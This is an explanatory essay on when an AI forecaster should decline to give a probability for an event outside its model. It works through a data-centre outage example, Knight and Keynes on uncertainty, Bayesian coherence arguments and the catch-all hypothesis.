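# When an AI should decline to assign a probability to an event outside its model

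## What it means for an event to lie outside a model

Modern forecasting usually means attaching probabilities to a list of possibilities. A weather service's list may hold only rain and no rain, while an insurer's may include fire, flood, theft and many other events. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also forecast this way, and their probabilities, like a human analyst's, cover only what is on the list. The psychologists Smithson and Shou, in *How Big Is (Sample) Space?*, observe that standard probability theory takes the full set of possible states as given. Forecasters often don't know that full set. Smithson (2022), in *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, gives the example of a pandemic in which officials set lockdown rules with the delta and omicron variants in mind, while an unidentified variant may already be spreading.

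Someone will eventually ask a forecaster about an event its model leaves out. The forecaster could give a probability, decline to, or do something in between. The right choice depends on what the forecaster lacks, and people use "unknowable" for cases where quite different things are missing.

### The unlisted outage

Suppose a data-centre operator uses an AI to forecast next year's outages. The AI considers three causes: a power failure (6%), a cooling failure (3%) and a software fault (1%). It assumes that at most one of them will bring the centre down, and assigns the remaining 90% to a year without an outage. The operator then asks for the probability of an outage from a cause that is not on the list.

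The probability p of an unlisted outage determines whether a general backup is worth buying. The backup works whatever the cause, costs 2 units, and would avert a loss of 100 units from an unlisted outage. Suppose the operator already has separate protection against the three listed causes, so the backup adds protection only against unlisted ones. It then saves 100p units on average, so it is worth buying when p exceeds 2%.

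The model implies that p is zero because its listed items, 6, 3, 1 and 90, were made to add up to 100. Taken literally, a p of zero makes the backup a waste of money. But a list of five causes, or of fifty, would have produced the same zero if made to add up to 100, so the zero is not evidence about data centres.

The forecaster's *hypothesis space* is the set of possibilities to which its model assigns probabilities, which here are the three causes and the uneventful year. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. In this example, the AI's credence in a power failure is 0.06. The *catch-all hypothesis* is that none of the listed hypotheses is true, and its credence in this model is 0. An *off-model event* is one that would happen in a way no hypothesis in the hypothesis space describes. The outage the operator is asking about is off-model for this AI.

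*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events, about 70 of them happen. Calibration is a property of a batch of forecasts, so one year at one data centre cannot show whether the AI's 6% forecast of a power failure was well calibrated. The *Brier score* of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the AI gives 0.06 to a power failure and the power fails, its score is (1 − 0.06)², or about 0.88. If the power stays on, its score is 0.06², or 0.0036.

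The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a way of grading under which stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster's credence in some event is p but the forecaster reports r. The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when r equals p. The AI's credence in an outage from any of its three causes is 0.10. Reporting 0.10 gives an expected score of 0.09, while reporting either 0 or 0.20 gives 0.10. The rule therefore penalises reports above or below the forecaster's credence. It rewards a forecaster for reporting the credence it has, but does not help it form one.

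### Four kinds of unknowable question

Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, but a forecaster knows everything needed to assign a probability. There are two outcomes, each has probability one half, and studying the coin further will not improve on that. "50%" is therefore a full answer to how likely heads is, and a forecaster who declined to give it would be withholding something they know.

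Other questions look unknowable only because the forecaster hasn't seen the record. For example, whether the centre's emergency generator passed its last inspection is already settled, and the result is on file somewhere. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, point out that when an unknown concerns something already settled, only one value is genuinely possible, whatever the person asking believes. A probability can serve as a stopgap, but if there is time, the sensible response is to check the record.

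Some questions have no definite content yet. "Will the data centre have a serious incident next year?" has no answer until someone decides what counts as serious. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an internal limit of probability theory. The theory presupposes well-defined propositions and measurable events, and it can quantify uncertainty about facts but cannot express imprecision in the concepts that describe them. More data would not fix the question about the data centre, but it would become an ordinary question if "serious" were defined as, say, "offline for more than thirty minutes".

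The unlisted outage differs from all of these because the AI has no hypothesis about how it would come about. The question is clear enough, since engineers could say afterwards whether such an outage had happened. But no file holds the answer, because the year hasn't happened yet, and no known chance mechanism governs the outage as one governs the coin. In *The anatomy of ignorance*, Roy and Zeckhauser place situations like this at the far end of a continuum. A roll of two dice involves risk, because the outcomes and their probabilities are known. The stock market a year from now involves uncertainty, because the outcomes are known but their probabilities aren't. They call the far end ignorance, where some of the potential outcomes are not even identified.

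Real questions can belong to more than one of these kinds. The outage question is partly ill-defined, because a flood that cuts the power could count as a power failure or as an unlisted cause, and the operator has to decide which before the AI's answer means anything. The question may also involve a missing fact, since industry records might show how often past outages had causes that no one had planned for. An AI that can consult such records shouldn't claim ignorance without doing so.

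Doubt about the listed figures does not put an event outside the model. The operator might wonder whether the power risk is 6% or nearer 8%, or whether cooling failures tend to follow power failures, in which case the causes are not exclusive. Spiegelhalter and Riesch (2011), in *Don't know, can't know*, sort the uncertainties of risk analysis into five levels. Three lie within the model and cover uncertainty about the event, about the parameters and about which model to use. All three arise for the power failure. The other two levels are "extra-model", and they include the unlisted outage.

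### Two ways of arriving at 50%

A forecaster who has no idea whether an event will happen knows less about it than about a fair coin toss, and assigning 50% to both would hide that difference.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) compared two urns. We know that the first contains black and white balls in equal proportions. The second contains them in unknown proportions, and we have no reason to expect one colour over the other. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in each case, but the arguments for it differ in "weight", Keynes's term for the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, as opposed to the balance of that evidence for and against.

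New evidence affects the two urns differently. If we draw ten white balls in a row from the first urn, putting each one back, the probability of white on the next draw is still one half, because we know what the urn contains. The same run from the second urn should change our probability considerably, by an amount that depends on what we assumed at the start. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every proportion as equally likely beforehand, gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n white balls in n draws, so one white ball raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and ten raise it to 11/12. Keynes found it absurd that a single instance should justify odds of 2 to 1 on a generalisation, but we can reject the rule's exact figures and still accept that the draws should change our probability for the second urn and not the first.

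Frank Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that when we call heads and tails equally likely, we know there is no reason for one to come up rather than the other, which is more than not knowing of a reason. Yet he conceded that this difference may not matter in practice for a single bet. A man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were even, although someone better informed knows that there are three red balls for every black one.

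The two 50% probabilities can support the same bet today and still differ in how much anyone should trust them or pay to improve them. Both assume a complete list of colours, so neither accounts for a green ball. The AI has no such list of possibilities for the data centre. Someone who gave the unlisted outage a probability of 50%, because it will either happen or not, would value the 2-unit backup at 50 units. Someone who added it to the AI's four existing hypotheses and gave all five equal shares would get 20%. The two answers differ because of how the possibilities were counted, not because of any fact about data centres.

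### Knight and Keynes on what cannot be measured

Knight is the usual source for the distinction between risk and uncertainty. He proposed keeping "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He kept "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists. In his example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory forms an estimate, and even estimates how good that estimate is, without any table of comparable decisions to draw on. Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937) drew much the same line in *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain and the weather is only moderately so, but the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years are uncertain. He wrote that there is no scientific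 basis for any calculable probability on such matters: "We simply do not know." He added that we still have to act, and mostly behave as if we had done the calculation. The forum post *Risk and uncertainty* quotes a statement of the distinction from Dominic Roser, who argues against it.

Keynes's examples are all things a forecaster can list. Everyone in 1937 could describe a European war, and copper would have some price. Knight briefly mentions occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgment, but he does not build on them. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, read Knight as implying that under uncertainty the possible events are known and only their probabilities are missing. On that reading, an off-model event is further from risk than the uncertainty Knight mainly had in mind.

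### Naming an event without modelling it

Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde illustrate that further step with roulette. A European wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. A gambler who has only ever heard of the European kind sits down at an American table and gives each of the 37 familiar pockets a probability of 1/37, or about 2.7%. These add up to 1, which leaves no probability for 00, although it comes up on average once in 38 spins. A second gambler, who knows both kinds of wheel but mistakes this one for European, has thought of 00 and ruled it out.

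Both gamblers are wrong about 00, and both put all their probability on the other pockets. The second gambler has 00 as a hypothesis and gives it a credence of zero, so one look at the wheel would correct the mistake. For the first gambler, 00 is off-model, so there is no credence to correct until the gambler learns that such a pocket can exist.

The first gambler could still understand the question "might the ball land somewhere you haven't listed?", and could even bet on it. Similarly, "a new kind of outage" describes an event only by excluding the known kinds, without saying what would fail or how. Being able to state a question clearly is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has a model of the answer. Barth and Schreft argue that judging how likely an event is requires a roughly correct model of cause and effect. In their view, someone may even have contemplated an event in advance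 and still have misunderstood its meaning and implications so badly that the event overturns the common view of what is possible.

The line can also move. If the AI thinks of a solar storm that damages transformers, and finds some basis for estimating how often such storms occur, it can add a fifth hypothesis, and an outage from that cause is no longer off-model. The catch-all then covers slightly less, but it remains. Where the line falls also depends on who is forecasting. Barth and Schreft cite the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that the September 11, 2001 attacks were a black swan (his term for an extreme event outside regular expectations) for many people, but not for those who planned them.

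### Four possible answers

The operator is still waiting for a reply about the unlisted outage. The AI could give any of these:

- A number. The AI states one credence, perhaps 1% or 3%, and the operator compares it with the 2% threshold. The first figure means no backup and the second means buying one.
- A reserve. The AI holds back some probability for the catch-all before anyone asks, say 4%, and scales its listed hypotheses down to fit the other 96%, so that power failure drops from 6% to 5.76%. This also yields a number in the end. It comes from a standing allowance for the list's incompleteness, however, and not from a judgment about this one event.
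- A range. The AI answers "between 0.5% and 5%", which is a simple case of *imprecise probability*, the representation of a belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. That range straddles 2%, so the operator needs some further rule for deciding. At the extreme the range runs from 0 to 1 and commits the AI to nothing.
- No probability. The AI declines to state a credence, which in work on language models goes by the name of *abstention*. It can still describe a few ways an unlisted outage might come about (*scenarios*, offered without any claim about how likely they are) or explain what its model leaves out. The operator then has to decide on the backup without a figure to set against the 2%.

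## The case for always giving a number

The usual case for giving the operator a single credence rests on the Bayesian view that a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. Bruno de Finetti, one of the view's founders, held that probability belongs to a person's description of the world, not to the world itself. But Dawid writes in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity* (2018) that "subjective" does not mean "anything goes", and that the description should take full account of what the person knows. If de Finetti was right, there is no true probability of an unlisted outage for the AI to discover or miss. The AI can only report its own credence, and it understands the question well enough to form one.

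This view leaves little room for Knight and Keynes's distinction between risk and uncertainty. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, the two become indistinguishable once we can infer a person's probability for any event from the odds at which she would bet on it. She then has a probability for the price of copper in twenty years, just as she does for a spin of the roulette wheel. The British statistician Dennis Lindley applied the view to computers early on. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Lindley, 1987), he argued that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and that it can do anything rival methods can do, but better.

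### Measuring a belief

Lindley's *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) describes a way to turn a belief into a number. Someone will draw a ball at random from an urn of 1,000 balls, identical except for colour, and the AI compares the chance that it is red with the chance of an unlisted outage next year. A red ball is clearly likelier if 500 of the balls are red, but the outage may seem likelier if only one is. If the two seem equally likely when 30 balls are red, the AI's credence in the outage is 30/1,000, or 3%. The rules of probability then follow from the rules for proportions. If 30 balls are red and 60 are blue, 90 are coloured, and credences in events that exclude each other must add up in the same way.

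Lindley did not assume that the matching number of balls is easy to find. He pointed out that people who cannot measure the distance to the Moon still believe that there is one. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the Moon's distance doesn't depend on who is asking, while Bayesians themselves hold that a credence exists only in the forecaster. The forum post *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective*, a sympathetic review of objections to the view, concedes that an agent that has never considered an event has no probability for it stored in memory, and that the number someone gives when asked might vary from 10% to 90% depending on mood and wording.

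Bayesians reply that we nearly always know something. Lindley challenged anyone to name a real quantity they knew nothing about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, makes a similar point in *I don't know* (Yudkowsky, 2006), using an apple tree that neither he nor the person he is talking to has seen. He guesses that it has between 10 and 1,000 apples. If someone offered him a million dollars to one that it had fewer than 20, he would take the bet, so he must already give that possibility a significant probability. The AI likewise knows a good deal about the unlisted outage. For example, most data centres run through most years without an outage, and engineers have usually thought of the most common causes of failure.

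When someone has no evidence at all about a question, such as what an alien is named, Yudkowsky recommends an "ignorance prior" that spreads probability evenly over all the possibilities. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He says people find this answer absurd because they know quite a lot, including that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

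This fallback is the weakest part of the position. Spreading probability evenly gave the unlisted outage 50% or 20%, depending on how we counted the possibilities, and Lindley has an example in which even a fixed list of possibilities doesn't help. Suppose we know only that a quantity is a positive whole number, and we treat all such numbers alike. We could sort the numbers into groups of two odd and one even (1, 3 and 2, then 5, 7 and 4, and so on), using every number once. In each group the probability of an even number is 1/3, so it should be 1/3 overall. But we could also sort them into groups of two even and one odd (2, 4 and 1, then 6, 8 and 3, and so on), which makes the probability 2/3.

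Lindley took such contradictions as a reason not to derive probabilities from ignorance. He treated a probability as one person's judgment, based on what that person knows. On his view, the AI has to base a figure of 3% for the unlisted outage on what it knows about data centres, and the figure is only as good as that knowledge.

### What a choice reveals

The operator will either buy the backup or go without it. If the AI says "I don't know" and the operator therefore doesn't buy it, the centre is as unprotected as if the AI had said 1%. An operator who wants the lowest expected cost and doesn't buy is acting as if the probability of an unlisted outage were at most the 2% threshold, even if nobody has named a figure.

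Yudkowsky's example is cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. People who say they don't know whether it would work still either sign up or don't, and he expects that most won't. He suspects that people often use "I don't know" as cover for doing what they were going to do anyway, without examining the guess they are acting on. *I Don't Know*, a short reference entry by Davis, Nesov and PeerInfinity, adds that the "null plan is still a plan". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the reasoning to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. It concedes that probabilities extracted from experts' qualitative judgments are imprecise and contested, but argues that there is no alternative to them when doing nothing is one of the options.

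Silence therefore isn't neutral, but the operator's choice doesn't reveal an exact probability. An operator who declines the backup might have a credence of 0.1% or 1.9%, and one who buys it might have a credence of 3% or 60%. Offering the backup at other prices would narrow the range. The threshold is 1% at a price of 1 unit and 3% at 3 units, so someone who would buy at 2 units but not at 3 is acting on a credence between 2% and 3%. But the operator faces only one price, and for that decision the AI would be just as useful if it said only "more than 2%", provided that it was right.

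Inferring the operator's credence from their choice also assumes that they are trying to minimise expected cost. They might instead buy the backup because a company rule requires insurance against anything that would close the business, or because a competitor has one. We can still work out which probabilities would have justified the purchase, but these may not reflect what the operator believes. One defender of "no belief", replying to the forum post *Unknown unknowns*, similarly argues that although we have to make a decision, it need not be a calculated one.

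The same post gives another argument against treating "no belief" as a separate state. Suppose the AI starts with no probability for an unlisted outage, and the operator shows it incident reports one at a time. If it eventually says 3%, one report must have moved it from no probability to a number, and it is hard to see why that report should matter so much when the earlier ones didn't matter at all. This is a good objection to requiring a fixed amount of evidence before giving a probability. It is weaker for off-model events, where a sudden change can be reasonable. The roulette player who has never heard of a 00 pocket has no credence in it until they see the wheel, and then immediately has one.

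Yudkowsky accepts saying "I don't know" in some cases, though he calls it "always something to say, not to think". If the listener has the same information and would reach the same odds, a number adds nothing. If the listener would mistake a guess for real knowledge, "I don't know" may mislead them less. But he warns that a boss who hears it will still have to make a plan, and will make it without whatever the speaker knew. The same applies to an AI, which may have read thousands of outage reports that the operator has not. If it only declines to answer, the operator has to decide without that information.

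### Prices that guarantee a loss

The best-known Bayesian argument treats credences as betting prices. Suppose the AI will buy or sell, at the same price, tickets that each pay 100 units if a given event happens. It prices an outage from a listed cause at 10, an outage from an unlisted cause at 4, and a year without an outage at 90. Exactly one of the three will happen. A trader who sells the AI one ticket of each kind collects 104 and later pays out 100, so the AI loses 4 whichever happens. If its prices had added up to 96, the trader could have bought all three tickets and made the same profit. Bettors call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved in *La prévision* (1937) that someone is safe from Dutch books exactly when their prices obey the rules of probability. Credences that obey those rules are called *coherent*.

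Frank Ramsey had reached the same conclusion in 1926 by asking how we should make decisions under uncertainty. He showed that a few reasonable-looking assumptions about consistent choice require our degrees of belief to follow the probability rules. Lindley thought it significant that arguments from urns, bets, scoring rules and choices all reach this conclusion, and in a lecture he spoke of "the inevitability of probability" (Lindley, 1990).

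Coherence does little to determine which number to give, though. The AI's original 10% for a listed cause, 90% for an uneventful year and 0 for an unlisted cause add up to 100%, and so do 9.5%, 85.5% and 5%. No trader can guarantee a profit by betting against either set, yet the backup is worthless under the first and a bargain under the second. Lindley's ground for rejecting the zero was what he called Cromwell's rule, which reserves a probability of 1 for what follows logically from what you know and 0 for what is logically impossible. An outage from an unlisted cause is logically possible, so its probability must be above zero, but the rule doesn't determine how far above.

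Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, treated the credences of small language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, as prices and looked for sets of bets that would guarantee a profit against them. The credences were already close to coherent within one question format, but when he changed the format, or asked about a statement and its negation, he could extract a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training against an adversary that placed such bets cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs settled into uninformative answers until he added a term that rewarded calibration. At 7 billion parameters, some of the apparent coherence came from models giving near-maximal confidence to most items. Dragonevskiy concludes that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. An AI asked about an unlisted outage could pass every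 test of this kind and still have no basis for choosing its figure.

The Dutch book argument also depends on the AI having to buy and sell at one price, which real traders rarely do. Yudkowsky insists that "you have to bet at scalar odds", but a commenter on his post describes buying a bet on Hillary Clinton's election at 23 and selling at 29, while buying one on a successful cryonic revival at 8 and selling only at 44. The wider gap reflects the trader's greater uncertainty. Someone who quotes two sensible prices or refuses to trade cannot be forced into a sure loss, so the argument does not by itself rule out ranges or refusals. Lindley knew of the two-price theory but thought it an unnecessary complication, because he had yet to meet a case where a single probability was inadequate and a pair solved the problem.

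### Keeping score

Numbers have practical advantages over words. Alexander points out that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that people planning a Mars mission would want to act differently in the two cases. For the data-centre operator, "unlikely" could mean 1% or 5%, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Lindley mentions a politician who preferred adverbs to numbers, and remarks that adverbs are difficult to combine.

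A wrong number can also help improve the next forecast. Suppose the AI gives a 1% probability of an outage from an unlisted cause at each of 500 data centres. That implies about five outages. If there are fifteen, its figure was probably too low, and the error is large enough to change the operator's decision. For rare events, a simple count can reveal such an error more clearly than the Brier score, which here averages 0.0295 for a forecast of 1% throughout and 0.0291 for 3%. The count works even if all fifteen outages had different, unforeseen causes, since each still belongs in the unlisted category. It does assume that the centres are similar enough for surprises at one to be evidence about surprises at another.

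If the AI had declined 500 times, the operator would have learned the same frequency but nothing about how well the AI estimates it. That is a disadvantage of refusing, although a grader can still score a refusal by giving it a fixed value, such as 0.25, the Brier score that a 50% forecast always receives.

Alexander's main evidence that such numbers mean something is the forecasting team Samotsvety. If the team gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, he argues, that figure has properties that 38% doesn't have. The team's forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters would give similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on the team's figures would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If someone objects that 17% isn't a real probability, he is content to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. This is a strong reply to people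 who think only repeatable events have probabilities. But impeachment was a possibility everyone already knew about, and a good record on known possibilities may not carry over to events no one has described.

### When the argument itself may be flawed

Bayesians can account for events outside the model by assigning a probability to the model being wrong. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* suggests reading Keynes's "We simply do not know" as a claim that this probability is often large. Niven (2019), in *Fishing for the Unknown Unknowns*, goes furthest and holds that probability is all we need to analyse uncertainty. He gives unknown influences their own prior probability and updates it on data like any other. If the readings from a cooling system are ten times as probable with some unidentified influence at work as they are overall, the probability of such an influence rises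 tenfold. But this calculation requires someone to say how probable the readings would be under an influence that nobody has described. It can also detect only influences that are already affecting the data, so it would miss a cause that has never yet operated at this centre.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out a simpler version for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. When a safety report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, it has given the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, then

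P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion, to the total probability. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. The correction matters most when the original figure is tiny. It would hardly change the AI's 6% for a power failure, but it could completely change the zero for an unlisted outage.

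The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is their main example of a model failing in this way. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying theory, but their model of the explosion neglected lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and irradiated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one of the crew died. Anyone could have named a yield of 15 megatons beforehand, but the model lacked the process that produced it, so the explosion was off-model in the terms used here. The formula would not have revealed the missing reaction, but it would have given the designers a reason to put some probability on yields well outside the predicted range, even though they were experts who knew what was at stake.

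An obvious objection is that the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument is itself invented. If it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer becomes about 1 in 10,000. If it is 1 in a million, the answer is 1 in 500 million. In a *Physics World* column also called *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Robert Crease argues more generally that probabilities are "fictive" when they rest on unverified principles and no data from similar experiments, and that it would be folly to act on them (Crease, 2016). He was criticizing the claim that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world in some unforeseen way, and he says that someone with enough ingenuity could also find a non-zero probability that poetry leads to mass murder.

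Ord and colleagues answer with records of how often experts make mistakes. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. The risk analysis for an earlier American collider took around 30 steps to reach a bound of 2 in a billion per year, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Two researchers did point out a mistake in the analysis after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than the analysis had assumed, because nobody would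 be around to observe the alternative.

These records are a good answer to the charge that the chance of a flaw is made up. They don't help estimate the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw, since most mistakes in safety reports have no bearing on whether the world ends. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that chance is, so for the LHC they work backwards from the risk society would accept. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the safety case is 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They considered it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The operator can do the same with the backup. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that its list omits an important cause, the backup is worth buying only if an omitted cause would bring the centre down in more than 20%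 of years. An engineer may find it easier to judge whether it would than to answer the original question, although the 10% is still a guess.

The same worry about flawed assumptions can count against giving a number at all. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. It pairs this with a remark the physicist Lisa Randall made in another context, that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if its assumptions are much more uncertain than the risk. Ord and colleagues would respond by replacing the tiny figure with a larger one. A critic like Crease could reply that the larger figure is unreliable too.

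In some fields, researchers can estimate the size of the error from disagreements between independent measurements of the same quantity. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two methods for doing this. One treats a faulty measurement as uninformative, while the other treats it as biased but still informative. Both gave extreme values probabilities many orders of magnitude higher than the standard calculation did, and their results usually differed from each other by a factor of about ten. Hatfield found that difference comforting, given how hard it is to estimate such small probabilities. But a factor of ten could determine whether the backup is worth buying for the operator.

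## The case for reserving probability for unlisted possibilities

Cromwell's rule requires the AI to give some probability above zero to an outage with an unlisted cause. If the AI reserves that probability from the start, readers can see that the list may be incomplete, and the AI can draw on the reserve for any cause it thinks of later.

The philosopher Abner Shimony brought this idea into the theory of scientific inference in 1970, under the name "catch-all hypothesis". As Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) recount in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, he saw it as a way to represent a scientist's open-mindedness. He did not think it should have a probability, though, and suggested assigning probabilities only to the named hypotheses.

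Statisticians had already argued over this device in 1962, in an exchange that later reappeared online as *The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015). George Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list is complete, and that nobody can ever complete it. Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, replied that adding "something else" always completes the list. His example was the melting point of californium. Asking for it assumes the answer is a temperature, but the metal might vaporise without melting, or soften gradually like glass. Savage thought the probability of the extra entry would usually be "definitely very small". Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know.

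Lindley, who was also there, called this a red herring. His probabilities were conditional on the hypotheses people had suggested so far, and he reserved some probability ε for the rest. "I do not care what it is as long as it is not one," he said. Barnard pointed out that two such probabilities may not be comparable. Suppose we conclude that each of two pennies has a one-in-three chance of being unbiased, but we considered different alternatives for each. Lindley would have bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard replied that this makes sense only for someone who knows that one of the hypotheses considered is true.

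Barnard's argument is stronger in the data-centre operator's case. A bookmaker can call off a conditional bet and return the stake, but an operator whose centre fails for an unlisted reason still loses 100 units. The AI therefore has to say something about the size of ε.

### Where Bayes' theorem gets stuck

Giving the catch-all a starting probability is only half of what a Bayesian needs. The other half is its *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Call the listed hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, the catch-all C and the evidence E. Bayes' theorem then gives

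P(H₁ given E) = P(E given H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E given H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E given Hₙ)P(Hₙ) + P(E given C)P(C)].

Every term has a definite value except P(E given C), the probability of the evidence given the catch-all. The catch-all means only that none of the listed possibilities is true, which implies nothing about the evidence.

Suppose the AI has reserved 4% for unlisted possibilities and scaled its other probabilities down so that the total is still 100%. The centre then goes down while the power meter and the temperature log both look normal. The outage rules out an uneventful year and leaves four hypotheses.

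| Cause | Probability beforehand | Chance of normal readings, given this cause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power failure | 5.76% | 1% | 0.000576 |
| Cooling failure | 2.88% | 1% | 0.000288 |
| Software fault | 0.96% | 10% | 0.00096 |
| Something else | 4% | unknown | unknown |

If unlisted causes would leave both readings normal only one time in a thousand, the last product is 0.00004 and a software fault is the best explanation, at about 52%. If they would do so half the time, the last product is 0.02, and the probability of a software fault falls to 4% while that of an unlisted cause rises to 92%. The AI's conclusion depends almost entirely on how often unlisted causes would leave both readings normal, and it has no obvious way to find that out.

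In 1990, the philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of "the utter intractability of the likelihood on the catchall", which Romanovskiy (2022) discusses in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*. The catch-all includes every theory that scientists have yet to invent, so Salmon thought that estimating its likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science. Titelbaum (2024) gives the example of general relativity. If all we know is that the theory is false, it isn't clear what result to expect from any experiment.

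This difficulty does not always arise. Romanovskiy takes a counterexample from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush. If the only listed hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the likelihood of a positive test under the catch-all is the test's false-positive rate. Similarly, an engineer might know that unfamiliar faults take longer to repair than familiar ones, so a twelve-hour outage would be evidence for the catch-all. But the engineer's knowledge requires experience of past surprises, and there may be no comparable experience for a high-level scientific theory.

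Even an improbable "something else" can do significant harm when the evidence is surprising enough, contrary to what Savage hoped. In *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, Fitelson and Thomason (2008) imagine an urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents. The A theory, with a probability of about one half, is that every ball is marked A except for a single Z. The B theory, with a probability of about one quarter, is the same but with Bs, and so on through Y. The last theory, with a probability of about 1 in 67 million, is that every ball is marked Z.

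Someone draws a Z ball. If we had dropped the last theory as negligible, the A theory would still have a probability of one half, because all the remaining theories made a Z equally unlikely. If we had kept it, the A theory's probability would now be below one in a million. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can safely ignore very improbable or unknown theories only if we are certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if some known theory makes the evidence reasonably likely. An AI that reserves a tiny probability for unlisted causes could therefore ignore that reserve while outages look like ordinary power failures, but not when an outage resembles none of the listed causes.

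Salmon's own way out was to compare the listed hypotheses only with each other. The ratio

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = P(E given H₁)P(H₁) / P(E given H₂)P(H₂)

doesn't involve the catch-all at all. In the table, a software fault is 0.00096/0.000576, or about 1.7 times, as probable as a power failure, whatever the missing entries are. That would help a manager who has to choose between calling a programmer and calling an electrician. It is no use for deciding on a backup against unlisted causes, since the catch-all is exactly what the operator is asking about.

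### How large the reserve should be

Savage's "very small" was an impression, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2006) reached nearly the opposite view by looking at the history of science. He argued that at almost any time there were better theories than the ones scientists accepted, but nobody had thought of them yet. If that was true of earlier generations, it is probably true of ours, so a physicist should put a large share of probability, perhaps most of it, on "none of the current theories".

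De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* shows that a catch-all can be easier to assess than the hypotheses on the list. In her example, a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and you can think only of novels and poetry collections. You can be fairly confident that the book is neither, even if you have no idea which of the two is likelier. You can therefore know something relevant to the probability of a possibility you can't describe.

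De Canson's argument defeats the claim that no catch-all can have a reasonable probability, but it doesn't establish how often we have the kind of knowledge she describes. Romanovskiy accepts that the history of science justifies reserving a large probability for unlisted alternatives to high-level theories, but doubts that the argument extends much further. For example, historians disagree over whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas, and the failures of past theories of matter are little evidence about whether both accounts are wrong. Similarly, someone wondering whether she will end up at a restaurant she hasn't thought of may have no idea how likely that is.

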